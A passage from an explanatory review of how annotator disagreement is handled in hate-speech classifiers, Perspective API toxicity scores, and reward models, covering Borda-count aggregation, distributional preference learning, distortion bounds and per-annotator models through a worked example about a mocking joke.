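To rule out carelessness, Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words that annotators had highlighted as reasons. In 58.2% of pairs split between "hate" and "offensive", at least half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. They take this as a sign that people read the same content but drew the line between hateful and offensive in different places. But Mathew and colleagues collected the highlights after the vote. They asked annotators to mark words that could justify the winning label, and could not always get the original voters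 to do it. Two people justifying the label "hate speech" will probably highlight the same slur, regardless of how they or the original voters had voted.

Some of the labels do look like mistakes. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain posts that a classifier had apparently got wrong and found problems with the labels of 335. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about an identity group. The researchers' judgments are also opinions, and they reviewed only posts where the classifier disagreed with the label. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to distinguish sincere disagreement from a mistake.

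The confidence result is more worrying for anyone using such a classifier. When the majority-label model was wrong on a hate/offensive split, its average confidence was still 0.71, so a moderator who checked only low-confidence cases would miss many of these errors. The third model's figure of 0.50 is harder to interpret because averaging the predictions for 106 people who disagree automatically lowers confidence. Low confidence is a useful warning only if confidence stays higher on correct answers, and Muhumuza and colleagues report confidence only for errors.

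### When the targeted group is outvoted

HateXplain doesn't record who its annotators were, so nobody can check whether the dissenters belonged to the group a post attacked. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) argues that members of that group are usually the best judges of whether a statement demeans them, because they bear the harm and have the most relevant experience. If so, even a large majority of annotators can be wrong about whether a post is demeaning.

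Their data came from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), in which 17,280 people in the United States rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment. About 16% of the participants identified as LGBTQ+. If five participants are chosen at random, there is a 42% chance that none of them is LGBTQ+ and only about a 3% chance that at least three are. So many comments about gay people were rated by no one from the targeted group, which means the majority vote had no dissent from that group to discard.

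Fleisig and colleagues try to fill this gap by predicting ratings. One model identifies the group a comment targets. A second predicts how a particular annotator would rate the comment from 0 to 4. It uses the comment's text and a description of the annotator, including demographic details and answers about their experience online. Together, the models estimate how members of the targeted group would rate the comment. The average error in predicting the group's mean rating was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators.

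That is a useful improvement, but the system first has to identify the group a comment targets. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, it named exactly the right group or groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time. It most often missed groups defined by race. The results show that the targeted group's ratings are partly predictable, but they don't show that majorities are often wrong, because Fleisig and colleagues don't report how often the group and the majority reach opposite verdicts. They warn against using predicted opinions instead of recruiting more people from the group, and suggest using the predictions to decide which comments need more annotators or a human moderator.

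### One score for everyone

Many organisations have adopted the same toxicity score, from Perspective API. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a comment as toxic only if it is likely to drive someone away, but it doesn't specify whom, and people differ in what drives them away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, so some readers may stay for posts that make others leave. Jigsaw also lists research that found that annotators' identities significantly affect how they label comments about identity.

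Kumar and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with their participants' ratings, counting a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". Only about half of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or higher met that standard. But according to Perspective's documentation, as quoted in a GitHub question, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. The conflict is a little smaller than it looks, because a comment that most participants found "slightly toxic" counted as not toxic. The survey also deliberately included many contested comments, which inflates its overall rate of disagreement but shouldn't much affect a comparison within one range of scores.

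Majority voting doesn't explain most of this. Kumar and colleagues found that 82% of the 100 comments Perspective scored furthest above the participants' ratings contained profanity that the participants didn't mind. One was a compliment containing a swear word, which scored 0.83 although all five people found it not at all toxic. The classifier was stricter than nearly everyone on these comments because it had learned to react to certain words. Of the 100 comments it scored furthest below the ratings, 39% were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people.

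Kumar and colleagues propose letting each person set their own threshold. Perspective correctly predicted whether a participant would want to see a comment 37% of the time with the best single threshold for everybody, and 68% of the time on average with individual thresholds, which they describe as an 86% improvement. But the single threshold was a weak baseline because it hid nearly everything. Its reported precision and accuracy imply that participants wanted to hide only about a third of the comments, so a filter that hid nothing would have been right roughly 65% of the time. The researchers also appear to have fitted each person's threshold to the same 20 ratings they used to test it, which favours the individual thresholds. Separate thresholds for demographic groups helped much less, with the largest gain coming from grouping people by age.

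Researchers came to depend on Perspective anyway. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 compared other systems with it, and 140 used it as a tool: 50 to measure behaviour online, 29 to filter training text for language models, and 61 to evaluate language models. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing it, which changed the ranking of 37 language models on one benchmark. A reader comparing two papers from different years could easily have mistaken a change in Perspective for a change in the language models.

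Using one score at several stages also hides its errors. Perspective gave too many high scores to African-American English and reclaimed slurs. Developers who filtered training text with it therefore removed more of that writing, and their models became worse at understanding its writers. If they then graded the finished model with Perspective, they could not detect the loss from the grade. Outsiders can measure the bias, but because Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were, they can't determine whether it came from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, so competitors may be no better.

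Nobody will be able to rerun those studies after 31 December 2026, because Perspective API is closing. Its closure notice includes no help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Researchers can compare new classifiers against these scores, but can't use them to find out how Perspective would have scored other text. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so it reproduces the definition of toxicity used in that data.

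### The defence of majority labels

Voting removes errors. If three annotators each judge correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. With five annotators, it is right 94% of the time. A similar effect probably explains part of the difference in BabelSafe. But if each verdict had independently had a 72.6% chance of matching the dataset's label, the majority of ten would have matched about 89% of the labels. It matched only 82.7%, so people tended to reject the label together on some replies.

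The other argument is that a platform needs one rule. It can't remove a post only for the people who object, at least if the post is a threat or reveals someone's address. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes surveying people's beliefs from asking annotators to apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines. If annotators are supposed to apply the guidelines, one who substitutes a personal opinion has made a mistake, and outvoting them is reasonable.

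Clear rules can produce high agreement. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators applied a written safety policy to language models' responses and were unanimous on an average of 87.7% of them. But most of these responses came from attempts to trick a model into helping with something harmful, and such help is usually easier to recognize than a demeaning joke. Even for these attacks, unanimity fell to 64% for one type.

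*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), which proposes modelling annotators separately, points out that majority labels can also be inconsistent with one another. In a large project, different people judge different outputs, so two nearly identical jokes may get opposite labels because one panel was stricter. The classifier then learns from both labels as if both panels had applied the same standard.

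A developer can block or allow each output for everyone and still keep the individual annotators' verdicts, test the classifier against them, and send an output to a moderator when most annotators from the group it targets object. Some people will dislike whatever the developer decides, and a developer who has stored only majority labels can't tell who they are. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), Gordon said that the useful question is whether there is a better way to think about "whom you are making unhappy".

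## How reward models merge different people's preferences

Labeling by majority vote discards the minority's judgments before training starts. A developer can avoid this when training a reward model by including each annotator's choice between two outputs as a separate training example. The model still gives each output a single score, and the training procedure determines how much each person's choices affect it.

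Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke, and the developer compares three possible replies: a joke that mocks a religious group (Q), a harmless pun (P), and a refusal (R). The table shows how much people value each reply (its utility, in economists' terms), with the refusal set at 0.

| | Q (mocking joke) | P (pun) | R (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of people | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The other 20%, who belong to the group | −10 | 1 | 0 |
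| Average | −0.4 | 1 | 0 |

The developer never sees these numbers. Annotators only report which of two replies they prefer.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two outputs, the predicted probability that someone prefers a is

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

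Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. For every choice in the data, the training loss includes a penalty of

−log P(preferred output beats the other one).

The penalty is close to zero when the preferred output scores far above the other, and large when the other output scores higher. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the total penalty as small as possible. The formula treats all annotators as one person with a single set of values and some random variation. If 80% of people prefer Q to P, the effect on training is the same as if each person chose Q 80% of the time.

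Only the difference between two scores appears in the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Scores of 2.6, 1.9 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as −2.4, −3.1 and −5. Comparisons alone therefore don't determine where the line between acceptable and unacceptable outputs falls. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also questions whether comparisons define any meaningful numerical score beyond the order of the outputs.

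Training a chatbot on the scores doesn't create the missing line between acceptable and unacceptable replies. Developers usually reward the chatbot for high-scoring replies while keeping it close to its original behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the ideal result of this training is each reply's original probability multiplied by exp(k·r), where r is the reply's score and k sets how hard the training pushes, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Adding the same constant to every score has no effect, because it cancels out in the rescaling. If every reply the chatbot can produce is unacceptable, training still favours the least bad ones.

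A developer could use the refusal's score as a cutoff and reject any reply that scores below it. But which replies fall below the cutoff depends on how training merges people's choices.

### Merging by rank

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when there is hidden context, such as who made each choice, Bradley-Terry scores rank outputs by their Borda count. An output's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to one drawn at random from the set. Jean-Charles de Borda promoted an equivalent voting rule in the eighteenth century.

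In the example, 80% of people prefer Q to P, 80% prefer Q to R, and everyone prefers P to R. Counting a comparison of an output with itself as a half, the Borda counts are

Q: (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.70

P: (0.2 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.57

R: (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.23.

Q therefore gets the highest score, although it has the lowest average utility. It also scores well above the refusal, so a developer who used the refusal's score as the cutoff would accept Q.

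The reason lies in how training finds the best scores. At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference to the total. The slope of the loss with respect to r(a) is proportional to the sum, over all the other outputs b, of

(predicted share who prefer a to b) − (actual share who prefer a to b).

Setting this sum to zero makes each output's average predicted win rate equal its average actual win rate. Scores of about 2.6, 1.9 and 0 achieve this for the three replies.

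| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Q preferred to P | 80% | 67% |
| Q preferred to R | 80% | 93% |
| P preferred to R | 100% | 87% |

Each prediction is wrong by 13 points, but the errors cancel for every reply. In both columns, Q wins an average of 80% of its comparisons, P wins 60% and R wins 10%. Since a reply with a higher score always has a higher average predicted win rate, the replies with higher actual averages must have higher scores. Halpern and colleagues trace this match between predicted and actual averages to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in a tournament.

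The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs of outputs, and a model that can give each output whatever score fits best. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that Borda count and average utility give the same order if hidden context acts like the same kind of noise on every output. This fairly strict condition requires people's departures from the average utility to be independent from one output to the next and to follow the same distribution, which must not be too unusual. Annotators who misjudge every reply by a small random amount would satisfy it. The joke example doesn't, because everyone agrees about P and R but people split sharply over Q. The scores are therefore a good guide to average utility when disagreement is ordinary noise, but not when one output offends a particular group.

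Borda count can favour a minority's preference over the majority's. In one example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value output X at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Output Y is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and everyone values output Z at 2. X beats each alternative with 60% of the votes and has the highest average utility, at 6. But its Borda count is 0.57 and Y's is 0.60, because 90% of people prefer Y to Z. Halpern and colleagues say Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable outputs over polarising ones, and note the classic complaint that this can reward blandness.

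If the developer had taken a majority vote on each pair before training, X would have won. Halpern and colleagues point out that voting first changes the merging rule to Copeland's, which ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win. Keeping individual choices can give objectors more influence than majority labels do. It gave the 40% who disliked X enough influence to stop X from winning, but it did not give enough to the 20% who hated Q.

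Their influence depends partly on which outputs the developer samples, which has nothing to do with people's opinions. Suppose the developer had sampled four differently worded refusals instead of one. Everyone prefers P to each refusal, while only 80% prefer Q to each, so the extra refusals help P. Its Borda count would be 0.78 and Q's 0.75, so P, the pun, would win. This is a realistic problem because chatbots produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues propose giving less weight to outputs in crowded regions of an embedding space. The developer still has to choose how to measure similarity, and a different measure could change the winner.

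Training the chatbot can magnify the effect of a difference in scores. Q scores only about 0.7 higher than P, but with k set to 10, training multiplies the odds of Q over P by more than a thousand. A chatbot that was equally likely to give either before training would almost always tell the mocking joke afterwards, although one person in five objects to it.

### How strongly people object

If the −10 in the table were −1, the 20% would still prefer P to R and R to Q, so every comparison would be the same, and so would the trained reward model. But the average utility of Q would be 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, the highest of the three. The same data are therefore consistent with Q being either the best or the worst reply.

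The Borda count is equivalent to converting each person's utility for an output into a percentile within that person's own ranking, then averaging the percentiles. The 20% rank Q last whether they mildly dislike it or find it unbearable, so its percentile is the same in both cases. A different training method wouldn't help, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if people always pick the output they value more, no method can reliably recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, however many it receives.

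The paper's example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Reading about it would take them only a moment, but a poorer student may need the grant to afford college at all. When the reward model is trained on everyone's choices, the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

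Having people rate each output could supply the missing information, and a model that fits ratings by least squares does converge to average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In the version where the 20% value Q at −1, if one annotator in a hundred reported −50 instead, Q's average would drop from 1.4 to 0.91, and P would come out ahead. The developer can't check whether that annotator is exaggerating. Limiting the scale to between −2 and 2 would reduce the annotator's influence, but it would also hide most of the difference between −10 and −1. Ratings also bring back differences in strictness between annotators.

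Comparisons limit the power of an extreme annotator, who can do no more than put an output last, but they don't remove the incentive to lie. In the case of X, Y and Z, the supporters of X lose because Y beats Z so often. If X's supporters making up slightly more than 10% of all annotators pretended to prefer Z to Y, Y's Borda count would fall below X's and X would win. Such tactics require some knowledge of what the others prefer. Most annotators have neither that knowledge nor much reason to care, though a coordinated group might have both.

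Whether strength of feeling should count is partly a moral question. Someone who believes a reply is unacceptable because it demeans people may not think it matters how upset anyone is. But if a developer wants severe harm to a few people to outweigh mild amusement for many, they need information that ordinary comparisons don't contain.

### Scores that include disagreement

A single score also hides whether people disagreed. If two outputs have almost equal scores, everyone may be indifferent between them, or half the annotators may strongly prefer one and half the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning to tell these cases apart. It gives each output a range of possible utilities instead of one number.

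They tried two variants. In the mean-and-variance variant, the model gives each output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which describe a normal curve. In the categorical variant, it gives a probability for each of ten evenly spaced utilities, so the distribution can have any shape, including two separate peaks. To predict a choice, both variants work out how often a value drawn from one output's distribution would exceed a value drawn from the other's. For the normal curves, the penalty when someone prefers a to b is

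−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The categorical penalty is minus the logarithm of the total probability of all combinations in which a has the higher utility, with ties counting as half.

The amount of hidden context in a whole dataset can then be summarised as

r² = variance of the means across outputs / (variance of the means + average variance within an output).

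An r² of 1 would mean that the outputs explain all the variation in utility. The lower the r², the more of that variation comes from information the model never receives.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had chosen the more helpful reply in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others, so the hidden context was the instruction rather than the person. A model could infer the instruction from the user's prompt, because the harmlessness comparisons mostly involved prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 applied the original instruction, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time.

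For the mean-and-variance variant, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data, and 0.53 when the researchers combined them. For the categorical variant, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both variants thus detected the mixture without access to the instructions. But the mean-and-variance variant had the same r² on the combined data as the categorical variant had on the harmlessness data alone. A developer can therefore compare r² between datasets using the same variant, but can't treat any particular value as a sign of trouble.

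The researchers then tested each model on 187 pairs of replies, one harmful and one safe, to prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave. They counted how often the model gave the harmful reply the better score. They also counted how often its scores matched annotators' choices of the more helpful of two replies to ordinary prompts.

| Model | Training data | Harmful reply preferred | Agreement on helpfulness |
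|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, using the mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The "risk-averse" score was the first percentile of the distribution, so an output with a wide spread scored badly even if its mean was high. The improvement from 25.1% to 13.4% is a difference of 22 of the 187 pairs. It came entirely from the risk-averse scoring, since both variants did worse than the standard model when the researchers used the means. This scoring reduced agreement on helpfulness by about two percentage points. Separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness would also solve the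 problem, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge, but only if the developer knows which instruction applied to each comparison.

For the three replies to the request for a joke, the mean-and-variance variant can fit the comparisons almost perfectly. P and R get narrow curves close together, and Q gets a wide one whose mean is 0.84 standard deviations higher. The first percentile of Q's curve is well below P, so the risk-averse score favours P, the pun. But the spread of Q's curve reflects disagreement about Q, not how strongly the minority objects to it. The model would therefore be the same if the minority valued Q at −1, which would give Q the highest average utility.

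In this example, Q loses whenever the developer uses a percentile below the 20th. The percentile effectively sets how large a minority must be to block an output. At the first percentile, 2% of annotators would be enough, and they could be a small group with a serious objection or a few people clicking at random. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count random inconsistency as hidden context, so a wide spread, like a soft label, doesn't show whether the same people would object again.

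A normal curve also describes a divided public poorly. People assign Q a utility of either 2 or −10, so its mean of −0.4 matches no one's opinion. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated human ratings of the same response are often clustered or polarised instead of scattered around one value. The reward model it proposes can predict a distribution with several peaks, and did so more often for responses on which annotators disagreed more.

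Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, address the missing line. They note that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, doesn't change any predicted choice. Neither operation alters r² or the order of outputs at a given percentile, so the earlier results don't depend on the constant or multiplier. But because the predicted choices stay the same, training on comparisons doesn't fix a curve's position.

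One solution is to add two yes-or-no labels for each output, which record whether it is above a low quality threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an output passes the lower one 90% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time. The only normal curve that fits both figures has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.78. A developer could set the lower threshold at "acceptable" to recover the line between acceptable and unacceptable outputs, which comparisons leave out.

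Fang and colleagues generated the extra labels with other reward models or language models, and set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of the resulting scores. An output below the lower threshold therefore scored worse than most others, but wasn't necessarily unacceptable to anybody.

The experiments used reward models trained on four datasets in which annotators had often disagreed. With one of these, MultiPref, the standard Bradley-Terry model chose the right response in 71.7% of pairs on the RewardBench test. The mean-and-variance model scored 73.2% without extra labels and 80.4% with labels from one language model. On another test, the version with labels scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%. With a second dataset, HelpSteer3, labels from the same language model improved accuracy on both tests. Some of the gain probably came from what the labelling model had already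 learned about good responses, not only from fixing the position of the curves. Modelling the spread alone made little difference to accuracy.

### When a model overrules everyone

So far each output could have any score, but a real reward model computes scores from an embedding, so changing one score changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) examined how this affects two basic axioms from voting theory in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Pareto optimality requires that if every annotator prefers a to b, then a gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, it must produce that ranking.

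With unrestricted scores, Bradley-Terry training satisfies Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues proved that it can violate both axioms when the score is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the numbers in a fixed embedding. The same holds for a broad family of other penalties. So the trained model can give one output a higher score even when every annotator prefers the other.

A linear reward model can misrank a pair of replies even when everyone agreed on which was better, because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons. If many comparisons, or comparisons between very different embeddings, pull the weights in one direction, training may reduce the total loss by getting the unanimous pair wrong. Sometimes no linear score can produce the desired order. If the embedding contained only a measure of politeness, for example, a linear score could rank replies from rude to polite or from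 polite to rude, but couldn't put a moderately polite reply first.

Ge and colleagues proved that any method that produces linear scores from majority preferences alone must sometimes violate Pareto optimality. Majority preferences don't show which votes were unanimous, so the method can't give those pairs priority. They also designed a method that satisfies both axioms, but it needs more information than which side won each vote, and it assumes that a linear score could reproduce each annotator's own ranking.

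Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how often such violations occur with real people's rankings. Each person in a group of five had ranked the same four statements, which a language model had written on a discussion topic. The researchers combined 500 groups at a time, for a total of 2,000 statements, and fitted linear scores to a 768-number embedding of each statement. Bradley-Terry training reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five people agreed, and 22.71% of the pairs on which only a majority did. A method that penalises reversals more directly reduced these rates to 0.44% and 1.72%.

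The second method used the same embeddings, so most of the reversals came from how Bradley-Terry training chose the weights, not from the limits of a linear score. The 22.71% is less alarming than it looks because Borda count overrules some majorities by design, as it did with X and Y, and a three-to-two vote is weak evidence of what a larger group would prefer. The 2.24% is a clearer failure, because an ideal Borda ranking would never overrule a unanimous group. Nasipuri and colleagues also counted reversals among the same rankings they used to fit the scores, so the comparison doesn't show which method would do better on new statements.

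Many developers also adjust the embedding during training, which makes a reward model much more flexible, so Halpern and colleagues describe the linear case as a simplification. But greater flexibility doesn't guarantee that a model satisfies both axioms. Nasipuri and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that scores based on polynomials of limited degree can violate them too.

### How much average utility is lost

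Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly a method can serve people on average. They define its distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that some population gets only half the average utility it could have had.

One model of human choice assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people sometimes pick the output they value less. Each person picks output a over output b with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(a) − u(b)))), where u is that person's utility and β measures how reliably their choices follow it. With β = 5, someone who values one output at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

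Inconsistent choices carry a little information about how strongly people feel. People who mildly dislike Q will occasionally choose it, which people who hate it almost never do. With β = 1 and the utilities in the original table, 58.5% of choices would favour Q over P if the minority valued Q at −10, and 60.9% if they valued it at −1. But a developer who saw 60.9% could explain it in many other ways, such as a slightly smaller minority with a stronger objection.

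Gölz and colleagues proved that some loss is therefore unavoidable. If each person contributes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

For β = 5, the lower bound on distortion is about 2.5, so any method gives some population at most 40% of the achievable average. For large β, the bound approaches β/2. Borda count, and hence an ideal Bradley-Terry reward model, has a distortion of at least about β and possibly as much as a constant multiple of β².

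An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit of β/2. It looks for the chatbot whose replies would do best in direct comparisons against the strongest possible rival, without assigning scores. That chatbot may vary its replies. If most people prefer a to b, most prefer b to c, and most prefer c to a, no reply beats both of the others, so the chatbot gives each of them some of the time.

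The difference grows when developers keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour, as they usually do. Nash learning still has a distortion of about β/2, while the worst-case distortion for a reward model grows exponentially with β, and has no limit if the developer picks the two outputs in a comparison in a correlated way. The researchers constructed the populations behind these results to be difficult, so the results don't show how much utility ordinary chatbots lose.

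Nash learning wouldn't help the people whom Q mocks either. A majority prefers Q to each of the alternatives, so the method would choose Q every time. This failure is also minor when measured by distortion. If the utilities are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 by adding 10 to each and dividing by 12, Q averages 0.80 and P averages 0.92, a ratio of only 1.15, although Q gives a fifth of the population the lowest possible utility. A method can therefore come close to the best average and still leave the same minority badly off on every question.

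Collecting slightly more data from each annotator would make other goals possible. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, for linear scores, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out the types of people and how common each type is, provided the comparisons are recorded as coming from the same person. A developer could then favour outputs that are tolerable for every type. These results depend on assumptions about how people choose. Other researchers have tried to infer strength of preference from how long people take to answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that even maximising average utility may require knowing which annotator, or which type of annotator, made each choice, and that datasets often omit this information.

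## Models that represent each annotator separately

Soft labels and reward scores don't record who objected. If developers store each verdict with an annotator ID, they can train a model to predict how each annotator would judge a new output, and decide afterwards how to combine the predictions.

### One output head per annotator

The obvious approach is to train a separate classifier on each person's labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* tested this on 27,665 Gab posts, each labelled as hate speech or not by at least three of 18 annotators. The classifiers did badly because some annotators had labelled few posts and each classifier learned only from its own annotator's labels.

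A better design shares most of the model across annotators. One language model, the encoder, turns a post into an embedding of 768 numbers. Each annotator has a "head", a small final layer that converts the embedding into the probability that this person would call the post hate speech. If annotators 2, 5 and 11 labelled a post, training on it adjusts the encoder and their three heads, but not the other 15. The encoder therefore learns from every label, while each head learns only how its own annotator labels posts.

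The researchers compared the majority vote of the 18 heads with the annotators' actual majority label, using F1, a score that penalizes both missed hate speech and false alarms. The shared design scored 59.5 out of 100, a classifier trained on majority labels scored 57.3, and the separate classifiers scored 53.5. So within the shared design, keeping each annotator's labels separate during training slightly improved even the prediction of majority labels. The spread of the heads' votes also predicted how much people disagreed better than an ordinary classifier's confidence did.

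Each annotator's head needs many labels from that person. On an emotion dataset with 82 annotators, the shared design beat training on majority labels for only two of six emotions. Some annotators had never used a particular label in the training data, so their heads had no examples of it. After the researchers dropped the 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, the shared design did better on four of the six emotions, though by small margins. Sparse labels may also explain why predicting 106 annotators separately helped little on HateXplain.

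The final vote can also undo the benefit of separate heads. All the annotators who saw the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" called it hate speech, but only 44% of the heads predicted that label, so the model did not label it hate speech. Most of those heads represented annotators who had never seen the post, and their predicted votes outweighed the real ones. *Dealing with Disagreements* suggests keeping only the most accurate heads, but warns that selecting heads to match the majority could remove the annotators who disagree with it.

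### A learned embedding for each person

Training thousands of heads would take a lot of compute, and most would have too few labels. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, describes annotator embeddings as the design that works for large numbers of annotators. The model learns a short list of numbers for each annotator along with its other parameters. It combines this list with the text's embedding to predict that annotator's rating. Annotators who rate alike end up with similar lists, so one annotator's ratings help predict another's, much as a film service recommends what similar viewers liked.

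Gordon and colleagues built jury learning on this idea, using Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings. The jury learning model combines embeddings of the comment, the annotator, and the groups the annotator belongs to, such as race, gender and political affiliation. The group embeddings help when an annotator has given few ratings, and the annotator embedding captures how each annotator differs from their groups.

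The test used 5,000 comments that were not in the training data. On the scale from 0 to 4, an ordinary classifier's predictions were off from an individual's rating by 0.90 on average. A version of the model given only the annotator's groups was off by 0.81, and the full model by 0.61. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

Some of this improvement probably comes from learning how strict each person is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work that made individual predictions far more accurate just by tuning a classifier up or down for each annotator. A model that learned only strictness would rank comments in the same order for everyone, so it couldn't represent a person who objects to one kind of joke but tolerates everything else.

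Annotator embeddings don't always help much. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, used the same ratings and found that learned annotator embeddings reduced the error only from 0.81 to 0.80. When they instead wrote out each person's past ratings, survey answers and demographic details, and fed an embedding of this text and the comment to a small model, the error also fell to 0.61. Since both teams used the same data, the difference must come from how they built or trained their models, but neither paper identifies the cause.

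More generally, these models are worst at predicting annotators who often disagree with others. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, ran 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and measured how often each annotator's ratings differed from other people's ratings of the same text. The more an annotator disagreed with others, the larger the errors in predicting that annotator's ratings. The number of ratings an annotator had given made no significant difference. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), which concerns how people interpret the connection between sentences, found the same weakness in a model with annotator embeddings.

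Models that represent each annotator separately are meant to preserve minority judgments, but annotators who disagree with the majority are harder to learn from. Some of them may have been careless, but the difficulty also applies to sincere dissenters, because few other people's ratings resemble theirs. Grouping like-minded annotators, as in *Beyond Majority Voting*, doesn't solve this, because someone with unusual views still has to join a group that mostly disagrees with them.

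### Personal weights on shared features

Reward models can separate people in a similar way. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each output a few numbers called features, which are the same for everyone, and give each person a weight for each feature. Person h's score for an output is

r_h = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …,

where the f's are the output's features and the w's are that person's weights. Training learns both from comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and nobody has to say what the features are. For a new person, the developer freezes the features, asks for a few dozen comparisons and fits only the weights.

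Take the three replies to the request for a joke again, and suppose that training has found features for humour and mockery.

| Reply | Humour | Mockery | Score for 80% of people (weights 1 and 0) | Score for the other 20% (weights 1 and −12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q (mocking joke) | 2 | 1 | 2 | −10 |
| P (pun) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R (refusal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the minority, Q scores 1 × 2 − 12 × 1 = −10. So two features can reproduce everyone's utilities, which no single score could do. But the comparisons wouldn't determine the −12, because any mockery weight below −2 puts Q last.

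Another reply, S, is a pun that pities disabled people. It scores 1 for humour and 0 for mockery, as does the harmless pun P. A disabled user reports that she prefers P to S. Because the two replies have identical features, the model gives each a 50% chance of winning whatever her weights are. Changing her weights can't reduce the penalty, so her answer has no effect. If her weights are 1 for humour and 0 for mockery, the model also predicts a 73% chance that she would choose S over a refusal.

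Suppose the annotator then says she would rather have the refusal. Training can fit this preference only by lowering her weight on humour, so the model also predicts that she dislikes harmless puns. When an annotator objects to something the shared features don't capture, the model either misses the objection or treats it as an objection to something else.

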